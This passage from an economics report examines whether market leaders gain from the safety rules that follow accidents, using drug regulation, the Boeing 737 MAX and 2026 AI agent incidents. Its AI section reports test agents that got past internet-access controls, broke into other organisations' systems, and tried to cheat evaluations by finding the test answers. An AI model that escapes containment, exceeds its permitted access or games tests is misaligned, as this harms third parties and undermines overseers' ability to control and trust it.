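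This gap seems to have grown after the 1962 law. It depended strongly on characteristics of the disease but not on those of the company, which suggests that the FDA was responding to patients who still had no treatment rather than favouring powerful manufacturers. A large company would therefore have this advantage only for diseases where its drug came first, and so would a small company, if it could afford to get a drug that far.

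The delay for later drugs protects the income of the company that sells the first one. If a drug earns $20 million a month and a competitor would take a quarter of that, a delay of 3.6 months is worth $18 million. But the delay doesn't protect a company whose own drug has just proved dangerous. If the FDA withdraws the first drug for a disease, patients again lack a treatment, and the agency has more reason to review the next company's application quickly.

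### What investors expected before the 1962 law

Thomas measured what happened after the rules were in place. But a company deciding how carefully to test a drug can act only on what it expects to happen, and share prices are some evidence of expectations. As the previous section mentioned, Dranove and Olsen found that shares across the drug industry fell on news of dangerous side effects shortly before the 1962 law, and they then looked for the reason.

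Dranove and Olsen found no fall in sales of other drugs, which is evidence against the explanation that the news frightened patients and doctors away from medicines in general. The shares of European companies that did little business in America were unaffected, which is evidence against a second explanation, that investors decided modern drugs were riskier than they had thought and expected every manufacturer to face more recalls and lawsuits. That should have hurt European companies at least as much, since thalidomide was a German drug and most of its victims were outside the United States.

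Dranove and Olsen also examined drug recalls in the 1970s and 1980s. The recalls lowered the share prices of the companies that made the drugs, but not those of the rest of the industry. The strict law already existed by then, so another dangerous drug gave investors little reason to expect a new law.

The explanation that fits all three results is that investors expected a cost only in the American market and only in the early 1960s. Dranove and Olsen conclude that shareholders expected stricter and more expensive testing requirements. This supports the first premise, because it suggests that investors thought each new scandal made the law more likely. It is also consistent with Dowdell and colleagues' finding that, twenty years later, the shares of other drug companies fell around the proceedings on tamper-resistant packaging.

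The same result also counts against the idea that investors expected established companies to gain overall. The companies whose shares fell were already in the market, and their shares should have risen if investors had expected protection from newcomers to outweigh the law's costs. Suppose a scandal raises the chance of a law from 20% to 60%, and a drug company worth $1 billion then loses 2% of its value, or $20 million. Investors must think the law would cost the company $20 million ÷ 0.4 = $50 million, after counting anything it would gain from weaker competition. Investors in the actual companies may well have expected such a gain, but they thought the costs would be larger.

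Investors may have feared lower prices as well as more testing, because the scandal revived Kefauver's bill and his original aim was to make medicines cheaper. If so, the fall in share prices is weaker evidence about prior approval. The comparison also relies on ruling out every other plausible explanation, and it could have missed some of them, or small effects on sales or on European shares.

### Rivals' sales after a drug is withdrawn

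After the toy recalls of 2007, manufacturers with no recalls also lost sales. When a dangerous drug leaves the market, the effect on its competitors varies more.

Cawley and Rizzo (2008), in *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals*, studied what happened to the remaining drugs in six groups of similar medicines after withdrawals between 1997 and 2001. They found stronger evidence of harm to competitors than of gains. Patients used less of the remaining drugs for obesity, pain, high blood pressure and irritable bowel syndrome, while some competing drugs for heartburn and high cholesterol gained. Cawley and Rizzo think competitors are more likely to gain when the withdrawn drug had a large market share and a safety problem that similar drugs don't share.

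Zhang (2006), in *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure*, found clearer gains for competitors after the two largest withdrawals between 1996 and 2003, those of Rezulin, a diabetes drug made by Parke-Davis, and Baycol, a cholesterol drug made by Bayer. Sales of competing brands rose, although their marketing became less effective. Pfizer took over Parke-Davis's parent company a few months after the Rezulin withdrawal. The share prices of Pfizer and Bayer fell, and so did sales of the manufacturers' other brands.

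Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 after tests linked long-term use to heart attacks, and the withdrawal had both effects at once. Vioxx belonged to a new class of painkillers, the COX-2 inhibitors, which had American sales of $5.5 billion. Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013), in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*, used records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans, and a national survey of patients. They found mixed results for Vioxx's competitors within the class and gains for older kinds of painkillers. Total use of the COX-2 inhibitors and related drugs fell, so some patients seem to have given up this kind of treatment.

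The company at fault usually loses a lot, whatever happens to its competitors. Reason's *When the FDA Freaks Out About a Drug* (2011) quotes a study in which companies' shares fell by an average of 3% within three days of an FDA warning about one of their drugs, and by 11% within five days. *Unpacking the Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events* estimates an average loss of between $569 million and $882 million when a safety problem forces a company to change a drug's label. It attributes $186 million of this to lower sales of the drug and the rest, between two thirds and four fifths of the total, to a decline in the company's future innovation.

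These losses are a problem for the third premise. Even when the drug stays on the market, a new rule would have to be worth several hundred million dollars to the company at fault to offset most of an average loss. If competitors have a safe substitute ready, the company may also permanently lose customers to them. FDA approval might protect the company against some lawsuits, but that possibility belongs in the section on liability that offsets the gain.

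### Gaining on rivals while losing money

Dranove and Olsen found that investors expected the 1962 law to cost established companies money, which seems to conflict with Thomas's finding that the largest ones apparently came out ahead.

Both could be right if the law affected established companies differently. Suppose that nine listed companies lose 3% of their value and the tenth and largest gains 5%. A study of the whole industry would show an average loss of 2.2%, even though the leader gained. Separate share-price results for the companies with the largest research budgets would show whether this happened.

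Investors could also have been wrong. In 1962 they could easily foresee the cost of more tests, but perhaps not how many smaller companies would fall behind in research, or how long existing drugs would go without new competitors. If so, the largest companies received a gain that almost nobody expected. Executives might have been better informed than investors, but they too would have had to predict the effects of a law that Congress was still rewriting after the disaster. In that case, the third premise might hold for some companies, but the fourth, that the firm foresees its gain, would fail.

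The two studies also measure different things. Thomas weighed higher sales against lower research productivity. The other study used share prices, which reflect everything investors expect to affect profit, including the cost of a larger testing department and the risk of even stricter rules later. The law could therefore raise a company's sales and still lower its value.

If Thomas overestimated the gain to the largest companies, his main finding would still hold, because small companies clearly suffered much more. Suppose a law reduces a large company's annual profit from $1,000 million to $950 million and a small rival's from $100 million to $20 million. The large company becomes more dominant, as its share of their combined profit rises from 91% to 98%, and a critic could fairly say that the law favours it. But it also earns $50 million a year less, and if its own accident led to the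 law, that loss is part of the accident's cost to the company.

In that situation, the prospect of regulation makes the leader more careful. In the model's main example, the firm stands to lose $5 billion from an accident in damages and lost customers. If there is a 60% chance that the accident leads to rules that cost the firm a further $1 billion, its expected loss from an accident rises to $5.6 billion, and the chance of an accident falls from 2% to 1.8%. This is true even if the same rules would ruin every smaller rival. The leader becomes less careful only if the rules would raise its profit after compliance costs. Thomas found signs of such a gain at the largest drug companies, but investors in the early 1960s don't seem to have expected one for the industry as a whole.

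## Air crashes and aircraft certification

Unlike the companies behind the two drug disasters, Boeing was a market leader when two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Its lead was narrow. It delivered 806 airliners in 2018, while its European rival Airbus delivered 800. Almost no newcomer manages to enter the industry, partly because every new design needs prior approval. But this high entry barrier was not enough to make the accidents cheap for Boeing, which lost about $18 billion by its own early estimate.

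### How an airliner gets approved

No American airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer first presents the aircraft and applies. The FAA then settles the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet, and writes special conditions where needed. In the third phase, the manufacturer proposes how to show compliance with each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA decides whether the method is sound. The FAA next audits the factory. In the following phase, which is the most demanding, the manufacturer hands over engineering data and safety assessments, the FAA inspects prototypes, and pilots fly them. If everything is in order, the FAA issues the type certificate.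 A separate production certificate allows the manufacturer to build the aircraft in quantity.

Manufacturers rarely publish certification costs separately from development costs, but even a variation on an existing aircraft takes a great deal of testing. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the largest version of the MAX needed nearly 1,000 test flights, as well as 1,000 hours of ground tests. Most of the cost of this testing is fixed, so a manufacturer that sells few aircraft pays more per aircraft.

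A manufacturer with a type certificate can ask the FAA to amend it, and the review then concentrates on the changes and the parts they affect. A newcomer has no certificate to amend, so the rule works rather like a grandfather clause. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth aircraft derived from it. Whether using an amended certificate made the MAX more dangerous is disputed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a government-appointed panel of experts thought a completely new certificate would not have made the aircraft safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate let Boeing leave out modern systems for alerting the crew. The committee's staff thought a fresh review might have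 exposed the danger.

The FAA also delegates many of its checks. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, selected employees of the manufacturer approve tests and documents on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role before the crashes, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them. In *Airworthiness Certification*, the FAA denies that it has ever let companies certify themselves, and points out that Congress repeatedly told it to delegate more. The House Committee called the FAA's oversight of Boeing "grossly insufficient" and blamed regulatory capture.

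Delegation gives large manufacturers an advantage even when it works properly, much as Mattel benefited from permission to use its own laboratories. A company with hundreds of authorised staff can get routine approvals in-house, while a start-up has to wait for the FAA.

### A newcomer that failed without an accident

In 2008 Japan's Mitsubishi launched a regional jet programme, later named the SpaceJet, and planned to deliver the first aircraft in 2013. The jet didn't fly until 2015. In 2017 Mitsubishi announced that it would rearrange the electronics and wiring to meet certification requirements, which postponed the first delivery to 2020. It suspended most of the work in 2020 and cancelled the programme in February 2023 without having obtained a type certificate, after flying about 3,900 hours of tests and spending around ¥1 trillion ($7.6 billion).

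Mitsubishi admitted that it had not understood how complicated certification would be. Japan had last built an airliner of its own in the early 1970s, so hardly anyone in the country had experience getting one approved. The pandemic also hurt the project by reducing demand for new aircraft, and American airlines' contracts with their pilots limited the weight of regional jets, which kept the larger SpaceJet out of much of its intended market.

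Certification doesn't guarantee survival either. The Canadian company Bombardier won approval for its C Series airliner in 2015, but the programme had drained the company's finances, and in 2018 Airbus took control of the programme for one Canadian dollar.

These barriers protected the established manufacturers even though none of them had just had an accident. Only the protection that an accident adds counts as an entrenchment gain, and in aviation an accident could add little.

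### What the 737 MAX cost Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, a faulty reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Within days, regulators around the world had grounded the MAX. The FAA did not let it fly passengers again until November 2020.

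Airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery, and Boeing could no longer deliver its best-selling model. Its total deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, and a profit of $10.5 billion turned into a loss of $636 million, according to Boeing (2020). Fortune (2020) added up the costs Boeing had announced by January 2020: $9 billion from earlier quarters, another $2.6 billion to compensate airlines, $2.6 billion in higher production costs and $4 billion for restarting production slowly.

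Payments to the victims' families were a small part of what the crashes cost Boeing. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about the software. That included $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for relatives of the dead, and a fine of about $244 million. The relatives also sued, and Boeing settled most of those cases on confidential terms. The grounding hurt Boeing far more than the criminal and civil cases did.

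Ordinary crashes cost manufacturers much less. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that a manufacturer's shares lost an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. The MAX cost Boeing more than 800 times as much, before adjusting for inflation. The closest precedent is probably the Comet, the first jet airliner, which the British company de Havilland put into service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, and the redesigned aircraft didn't enter service until 1958, only weeks before Boeing's larger 707. De Havilland had lost its lead, and another manufacturer bought the company in 1960.

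The third premise, that the leader's gain offsets a meaningful part of its loss, therefore looks weak for a disaster on this scale. To offset even half of $18 billion over ten years, new rules would have had to raise Boeing's profit by $900 million a year. That is more than a tenth of what its airliner business earned in 2018, a very good year.

Boeing failed to prevent the crashes despite having an enormous financial reason to do so. The House Committee blames faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, pressure to keep up production, and poor management. Boeing was also hurrying to match Airbus's new A320neo. In the model, a firm knows how much each dollar of care reduces the risk. But a company that badly underestimates the risk will take too little care however much it stands to lose, and removing an entrenchment gain will not correct that mistake.

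Penalties for smaller failures had done little to help. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations against Boeing, for problems such as wrongly shaped fasteners and tools left inside aircraft. Boeing settled them all for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. It made more than $80 billion in gross profits over the period when most of the violations occurred.

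### Did the new rules favour anyone?

The crashes led to new rules, so the first premise holds here. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about every new system when they apply to amend a certificate. It also requires more thorough safety assessments and more study of how pilots react, and gives the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees may act on its behalf.

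These requirements delayed Boeing more than Airbus. The smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were still waiting for approval. AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) reports that the new law significantly prolonged certification of the MAX 7, which the FAA approved in August 2026. The MAX 10 followed in October, about six years after Boeing originally hoped to deliver it. During those years Airbus sold the A321neo, the MAX 10's closest competitor, while Boeing had no approved aircraft of the same size.

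Congress did give Boeing some relief. The Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, which would have forced Boeing to redesign the cockpit of both versions. Just before the deadline took effect, Congress lifted it for them. In exchange, it required a better way of detecting false sensor readings and a way for pilots to silence false warnings. Ryan reports that newly built 737s must have these features from October 2027, and that airlines must add them to existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. A small manufacturer would probably have found it harder to get Congress to change the law. But the exemption only reduced what the Act cost Boeing. It did not leave the company better off than if the crashes had never happened.

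Other restrictions applied to Boeing alone. After a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited 737 production to 38 a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. By autumn 2026 Boeing was aiming for 47 a month but could not make wings fast enough, according to Reuters' *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026).

On balance, the rules that followed the MAX crashes seem to have favoured Airbus. They may also have made entry harder for the Chinese manufacturer COMAC. Its C919 has had Chinese approval since 2022 but lacks a certificate from the United States or Europe. In 2025 the head of the European regulator expected the agency's review to take another three to six years. The wait benefits both Boeing and Airbus, but regulators would have examined an unfamiliar manufacturer carefully even without the crashes.

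### Customers with nowhere else to go

The older barriers probably did more for Boeing than the new rules, because they had left airlines with only two suppliers of large jets.

| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |

In 2019 Boeing delivered 426 fewer aircraft than the year before, but Airbus delivered only 63 more. Airbus's factories were already busy, and by the end of the year it had unfilled orders for about 7,500 aircraft, more than eight years of production. An airline that left Boeing's queue had to join the back of Airbus's. Some airlines still switched, including the Saudi airline flyadeal, which dropped a plan to buy up to 50 MAX aircraft and chose Airbus. But while the MAX was still grounded, IAG, the owner of British Airways, announced that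 it intended to buy 200 of them.

Suppose a third manufacturer had been ready to take a fifth of Boeing's customers. At the end of 2019 Boeing had orders for more than 5,400 airliners, worth $377 billion. Losing a fifth of these orders would have cost Boeing about $75 billion in revenue and, at its 2018 profit margin of 13.6%, roughly $10 billion in profit, in addition to the $18 billion. The lack of a third manufacturer would then have reduced the cost of the accident from $28 billion to $18 billion. By the model's formula, a firm that foresaw this would accept an accident chance 57% higher than if there were a third manufacturer.

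So a barrier that existed before the accident can also weaken the leader's care, although it creates no entrenchment gain.

Boeing has kept its customers but has not recovered financially. In October 2026 it received 165 orders and no cancellations, its best October since 1997, according to Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026). It delivered 524 aircraft in the first ten months of the year. Airbus still needed 160 deliveries at the end of November to reach its target of 870, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026), which implies it had delivered about 710. Boeing announced a third-quarter net loss of $116 million and debt of $45.9 billion, up from less than $14 billion at the end of 2018. The pandemic and trouble with other aircraft caused part of that debt.

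### What a crash costs an airline

Controls on routes and fares, rather than safety rules, once protected American airlines from new competitors. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes each airline could fly and what fares it could charge, and in forty years it did not admit a single new major airline. Congress began to dismantle these controls in 1978 but kept the safety rules, and dozens of new airlines started flying within a few years. The profits that airlines made under the board are therefore poor evidence that safety regulation entrenches established firms.

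An airline usually loses much less from a crash than Boeing did, because insurance covers most of its direct costs and it can keep flying. But insurance doesn't cover the loss of passengers who stay away. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand after crashes with the demand expected without them. It found little or no effect before deregulation and weak signs of one afterwards. The difference may be because passengers had fewer alternatives before deregulation.

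Moses and Savage report in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that after a crash, the airline's shares lost an average of $4.5 million in value, while the temporary fall in demand came to about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized airline. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a flight with empty seats costs nearly as much to operate as a full one, so most of the lost revenue should be lost profit. The estimate of lost demand was statistically weak and may be too high. Either way, the airline's loss is small compared with the harm. Even if each life were worth only $1 million, a crash that killed 100 people would cost society $100 million, about 22 times the average fall in share value.

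Whether rivals gain depends on where they fly. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, measured how much each of the other airlines' business overlapped with that of the airline that crashed, and estimated

abnormal return = a + b × overlap

A positive b means that passengers switch to direct competitors, and a negative a means that the crash makes people less willing to fly with anyone. The study found evidence of both effects. If a were −0.5% and b were 2%, for example, a rival airline with a 10% overlap would lose 0.3% of its value, one with a 25% overlap would neither gain nor lose, and one with a 50% overlap would gain 0.5%.

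The same reasoning suggests that an AI developer's closest competitors are the most likely to gain from its accident.

Because airlines' losses are this small, the third premise is easier to satisfy for them than for aircraft manufacturers. A rule worth $2 million to the airline at fault would offset almost half of the average fall in its share value. But a rule brings that gain only if it holds back the airline's rivals, and most safety rules for large airlines apply equally to all of them.

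### Rules for commuter airlines

Until the mid-1990s, American commuter airlines flying aircraft with 30 seats or fewer could follow less demanding safety rules than the major airlines. In December 1993 a commuter flight crashed near Hibbing, Minnesota, killing all 18 people on board. A year later another crashed near Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina, killing 15. In December 1995 the FAA required scheduled flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats to follow essentially the same rules as large jets, including tighter requirements for training and for the staff who plan and monitor flights.

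The major airlines already met these standards, so the change cost their own jet operations almost nothing. Small carriers had to spread a new cost over very few seats. If the extra staff and training cost $300 per flight, that would be $2 per seat on a 150-seat jet and nearly $16 on a 19-seat aircraft. Over the following years, airlines retired many of their 19-seat aircraft, partly because of the rules and partly because passengers preferred the new regional jets.

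This is the unequal burden that the second premise describes, but the accidents happened at small carriers, and the rule corrected a difference in safety standards. The major airlines may not have gained much either. Many commuter airlines carried passengers to the majors' hubs under contract, and American Airlines' parent company owned the one whose plane crashed in North Carolina. Higher costs for these carriers were partly costs for the majors. Large AI developers could be affected similarly if a rule burdened the small companies that build products on their models.

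### What aviation has that AI has less of

Four features of aviation make it harder for a company at fault to escape the consequences, and they are weaker or missing in AI.

- **Independent investigators.** In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't write or enforce the safety rules, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, it found that Boeing had failed to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and that the FAA had missed the mistake. No comparable body investigates AI accidents (see the section on safety rules that do not reward the firm at fault). Without one, a developer has more opportunity to present its own error as a problem of the whole industry, which needs rules for everyone.
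- **Clear attribution.** Flight recorders and wreckage usually allow investigators to establish what failed. When an AI agent does damage, the fault may lie with the model, with the company that built a product on it, or with the user's instructions, and the developer may hold most of the records.
- **Victims who are customers.** Passengers can avoid an airline, and airlines can press a manufacturer for compensation. Even so, Savage, a transport economist, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. People harmed by an AI system may have no dealings with its developer at all.
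- **Mandatory reporting.** American airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents immediately, including some in which nobody was hurt. California and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to report some serious incidents, but these duties are much newer and narrower.

Reporting also affects the first premise. If regulators learn about dangerous faults from near misses, they can tighten the rules before anyone dies, and a later accident then adds less to the chance of new rules.

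## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the rules proposed after them

In July 2026, two of the leading frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed within ten days of each other that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that carries out a task by acting on a computer, for example by running programs or opening websites. AI has had no disaster on the scale of the 737 MAX crashes, and legislators were already considering rules for these companies, so the incidents are the best available test of whether the argument holds for AI.

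### What the two companies disclosed

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to test how well they could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Many of the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

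At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

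After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environment. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests of a Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

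Neither company's account mentions injuries. Unlike the accidents in earlier sections, these happened during testing, which is normally a form of care. Here, care would have meant isolating the tests better and watching the agents more closely. Without these precautions, more testing could have caused more accidents of this kind.

### New rules were already on the way

Members of Congress responded within days with a House bill on "kill switches" (ways of shutting an AI system down), and 51 House Democrats sent letters. On 23 July, Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the risks of the most capable AI models. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), another sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its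 developer's testing environment "just this week".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the Senate hearing in September. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

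None of these responses is a new law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the two commissions are using powers they already had. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws on frontier AI before July.

Much of the federal legislation also began before the incidents. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that its sponsors published on 4 June (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The new bill's 74-page text carries a time stamp from the morning of 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters had almost no time to respond to it. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Trahan was moved to support the earlier draft by the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity, which was a warning about a danger,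 not an accident.

The companies had asked for rules too. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework on 2 June, a day after a White House order on advanced AI. In the same month Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that government action was at least a year behind the technology.

The first premise therefore gets only modest support. Suppose the incidents raised the chance of a federal law from 40% to 55%. In the model's main example, rules worth $5 billion to the leader would then reduce its net stake by 0.15 × $5 billion = $750 million, and its chance of an accident would rise from 2% to about 2.4%. The chance of an accident rose to 5% under the assumption that the rules would pass only after an accident.

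The incidents may have had more effect on what legislators are willing to pass. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that AI safety was a much less prominent political issue when the June draft appeared, and that stronger state laws are now imminent. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley suggested that developers should pay for whatever damage their systems cause. Such a law (discussed in the next section) would give the leading firm more reason to avoid accidents.

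Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst hesitated because they worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which severely restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate without restrictions. This disagreement could delay a law for years.

### What the two main proposals would require

The draft bill that Anthropic was offering lawmakers in October competes with the FRONTIER Act but has much in common with it. Neither would require prior approval, unlike the licensing law in the first invented example.

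Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report when it releases the model, and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger companies would have further duties, which depend on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

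- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a government-licensed evaluator to judge whether the plan is good enough, with a report at least every six months.

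Anthropic's draft would also rely on outside evaluators. It is based on a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. According to Digital Applied's *Anthropic's AI Policy Blueprint* (2026), the framework would have required testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so a law that used it could reach more developers.

The table compares the FRONTIER Act with the October draft. Its description of the draft comes from Hashim and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

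| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that could justify blocking a model | An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage | The same figures, but only for biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
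| Who may evaluate developers | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Organisations that register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who hires or pays them | The developer hires them, under federal rules on conflicts of interest | The developer may pay them, if the payment doesn't depend on the result |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Blocks new duties for developers on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar, but also stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

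The FRONTIER Act's list of causes is longer than the draft's. It includes chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as thefts and assaults by a model that no human is supervising.

The proposals differ most in how fast the government could act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, and then for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a judge, who would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluator's. The judge would also have to consider how much blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

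Neither proposal clearly fits the second premise, that the rules burden rivals more than the leading firm. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, says it applies to only a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone. A later section covers how well such size thresholds work.

A single national rule could help small developers. If each set of rules costs $3 million a year to follow, replacing ten state sets with one federal set would save a developer $27 million a year. That is 27% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $100 million and about 0.3% for one that takes in $10 billion. The smaller company would save this much only if the state laws applied to it. But the federal rule would also prevent states from adding stricter requirements, perhaps for a long time. The June draft would have blocked state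 laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while the FRONTIER Act sets no end date.

King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Each evaluator would propose its own methods, and the Commerce Department would decide whether they are adequate. But the department would still write minimum requirements for safety plans. If it copied them from one leading developer's plan, rivals would have to change more than that developer would.

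### Audits, computing and rivals abroad

Outside evaluation would probably cost little compared with the computing that frontier models need. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Evaluation costing $50 million a year would be 1.5% of that, and even the $400 million licence in the first invented example would be 12%. A company in the middle tier spends at least $333 million a year, and a $10 million audit would add 3%. A developer that can pay for the computing can almost certainly pay for the audit, so the computing is a much higher entry barrier than either bill.

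Delay could cost a developer far more than the evaluator's fee. If a new model would earn $300 million a month, a three-month review would cost its developer $900 million. The wait would be hardest for a newcomer with only one product. Neither proposal includes a routine wait before release. If a law added one after a worse accident, it would be much more like the rules for medicines and could protect the leading firms in the same way.

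The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some companies in the industry objected even to the June draft because of its audits and penalties. If all the leading developers had expected audits to drive out their competitors, they would have had less reason to complain.

Competition from companies that the rules would barely cover may be the strongest limit on the leaders' prices. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run a copy. OpenAI expects these open models to soon match the capabilities that its agents showed in July. The FRONTIER Act would not ban open models, but a developer that released the weights of an existing frontier model would normally have to reassess the risk and publish a new report.

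An emergency order would affect open and closed models differently. A company can switch off a closed model that it sells access to. If it has published a model's weights, it can stop offering them but can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The order would formally cover modified copies, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. After a serious accident with an open model, legislators might decide that only a ban on publishing weights would work. Such a ban could benefit the leading closed developers far more than any audit requirement, because it would remove competing models that customers can use without paying the developer for access. Neither proposal includes one.

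Chinese developers raise a similar problem. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", so it would cover a Chinese company that offered a large enough model to Americans. But fines are hard to collect from a company with no property in the United States. In the earlier example based on Salop and Scheffman's model, the dominant firm gained only because its rivals' higher costs pushed up the price. If the rivals were abroad and ignored the rule, the price would stay the same, and the dominant firm would lose the $1 a unit that the rule cost it.

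So the rules could favour the American leaders over American start-ups and still leave the leaders worse off, if foreign or open models compete for the same customers. How much worse off depends on whether those customers would accept a model that no evaluator has examined. A bank might refuse to use one, while a student probably wouldn't care.

### What the incidents cost

Neither company had publicly traded shares in July, so an event study can't measure what investors thought. OpenAI says it stopped using the research model, delayed training runs for its most advanced models and spent more on security. Anthropic says it stopped all its cybersecurity tests for a time. These steps cost both companies money and slowed their progress, but neither has published a figure.

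Customers had little reason to leave. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data or the products they use. The victims were other organisations, which may not have been customers of the company whose agents attacked them. A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in September asks the court to forbid unauthorised access to other people's systems but does not seek damages.

The July incident did not obviously reduce OpenAI's revenue. The company took in $10 billion from July to September, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Growth then seems to have stalled. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. If the incident had driven customers away,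 the slowdown would probably have begun sooner. Competition from other developers is at least as plausible an explanation.

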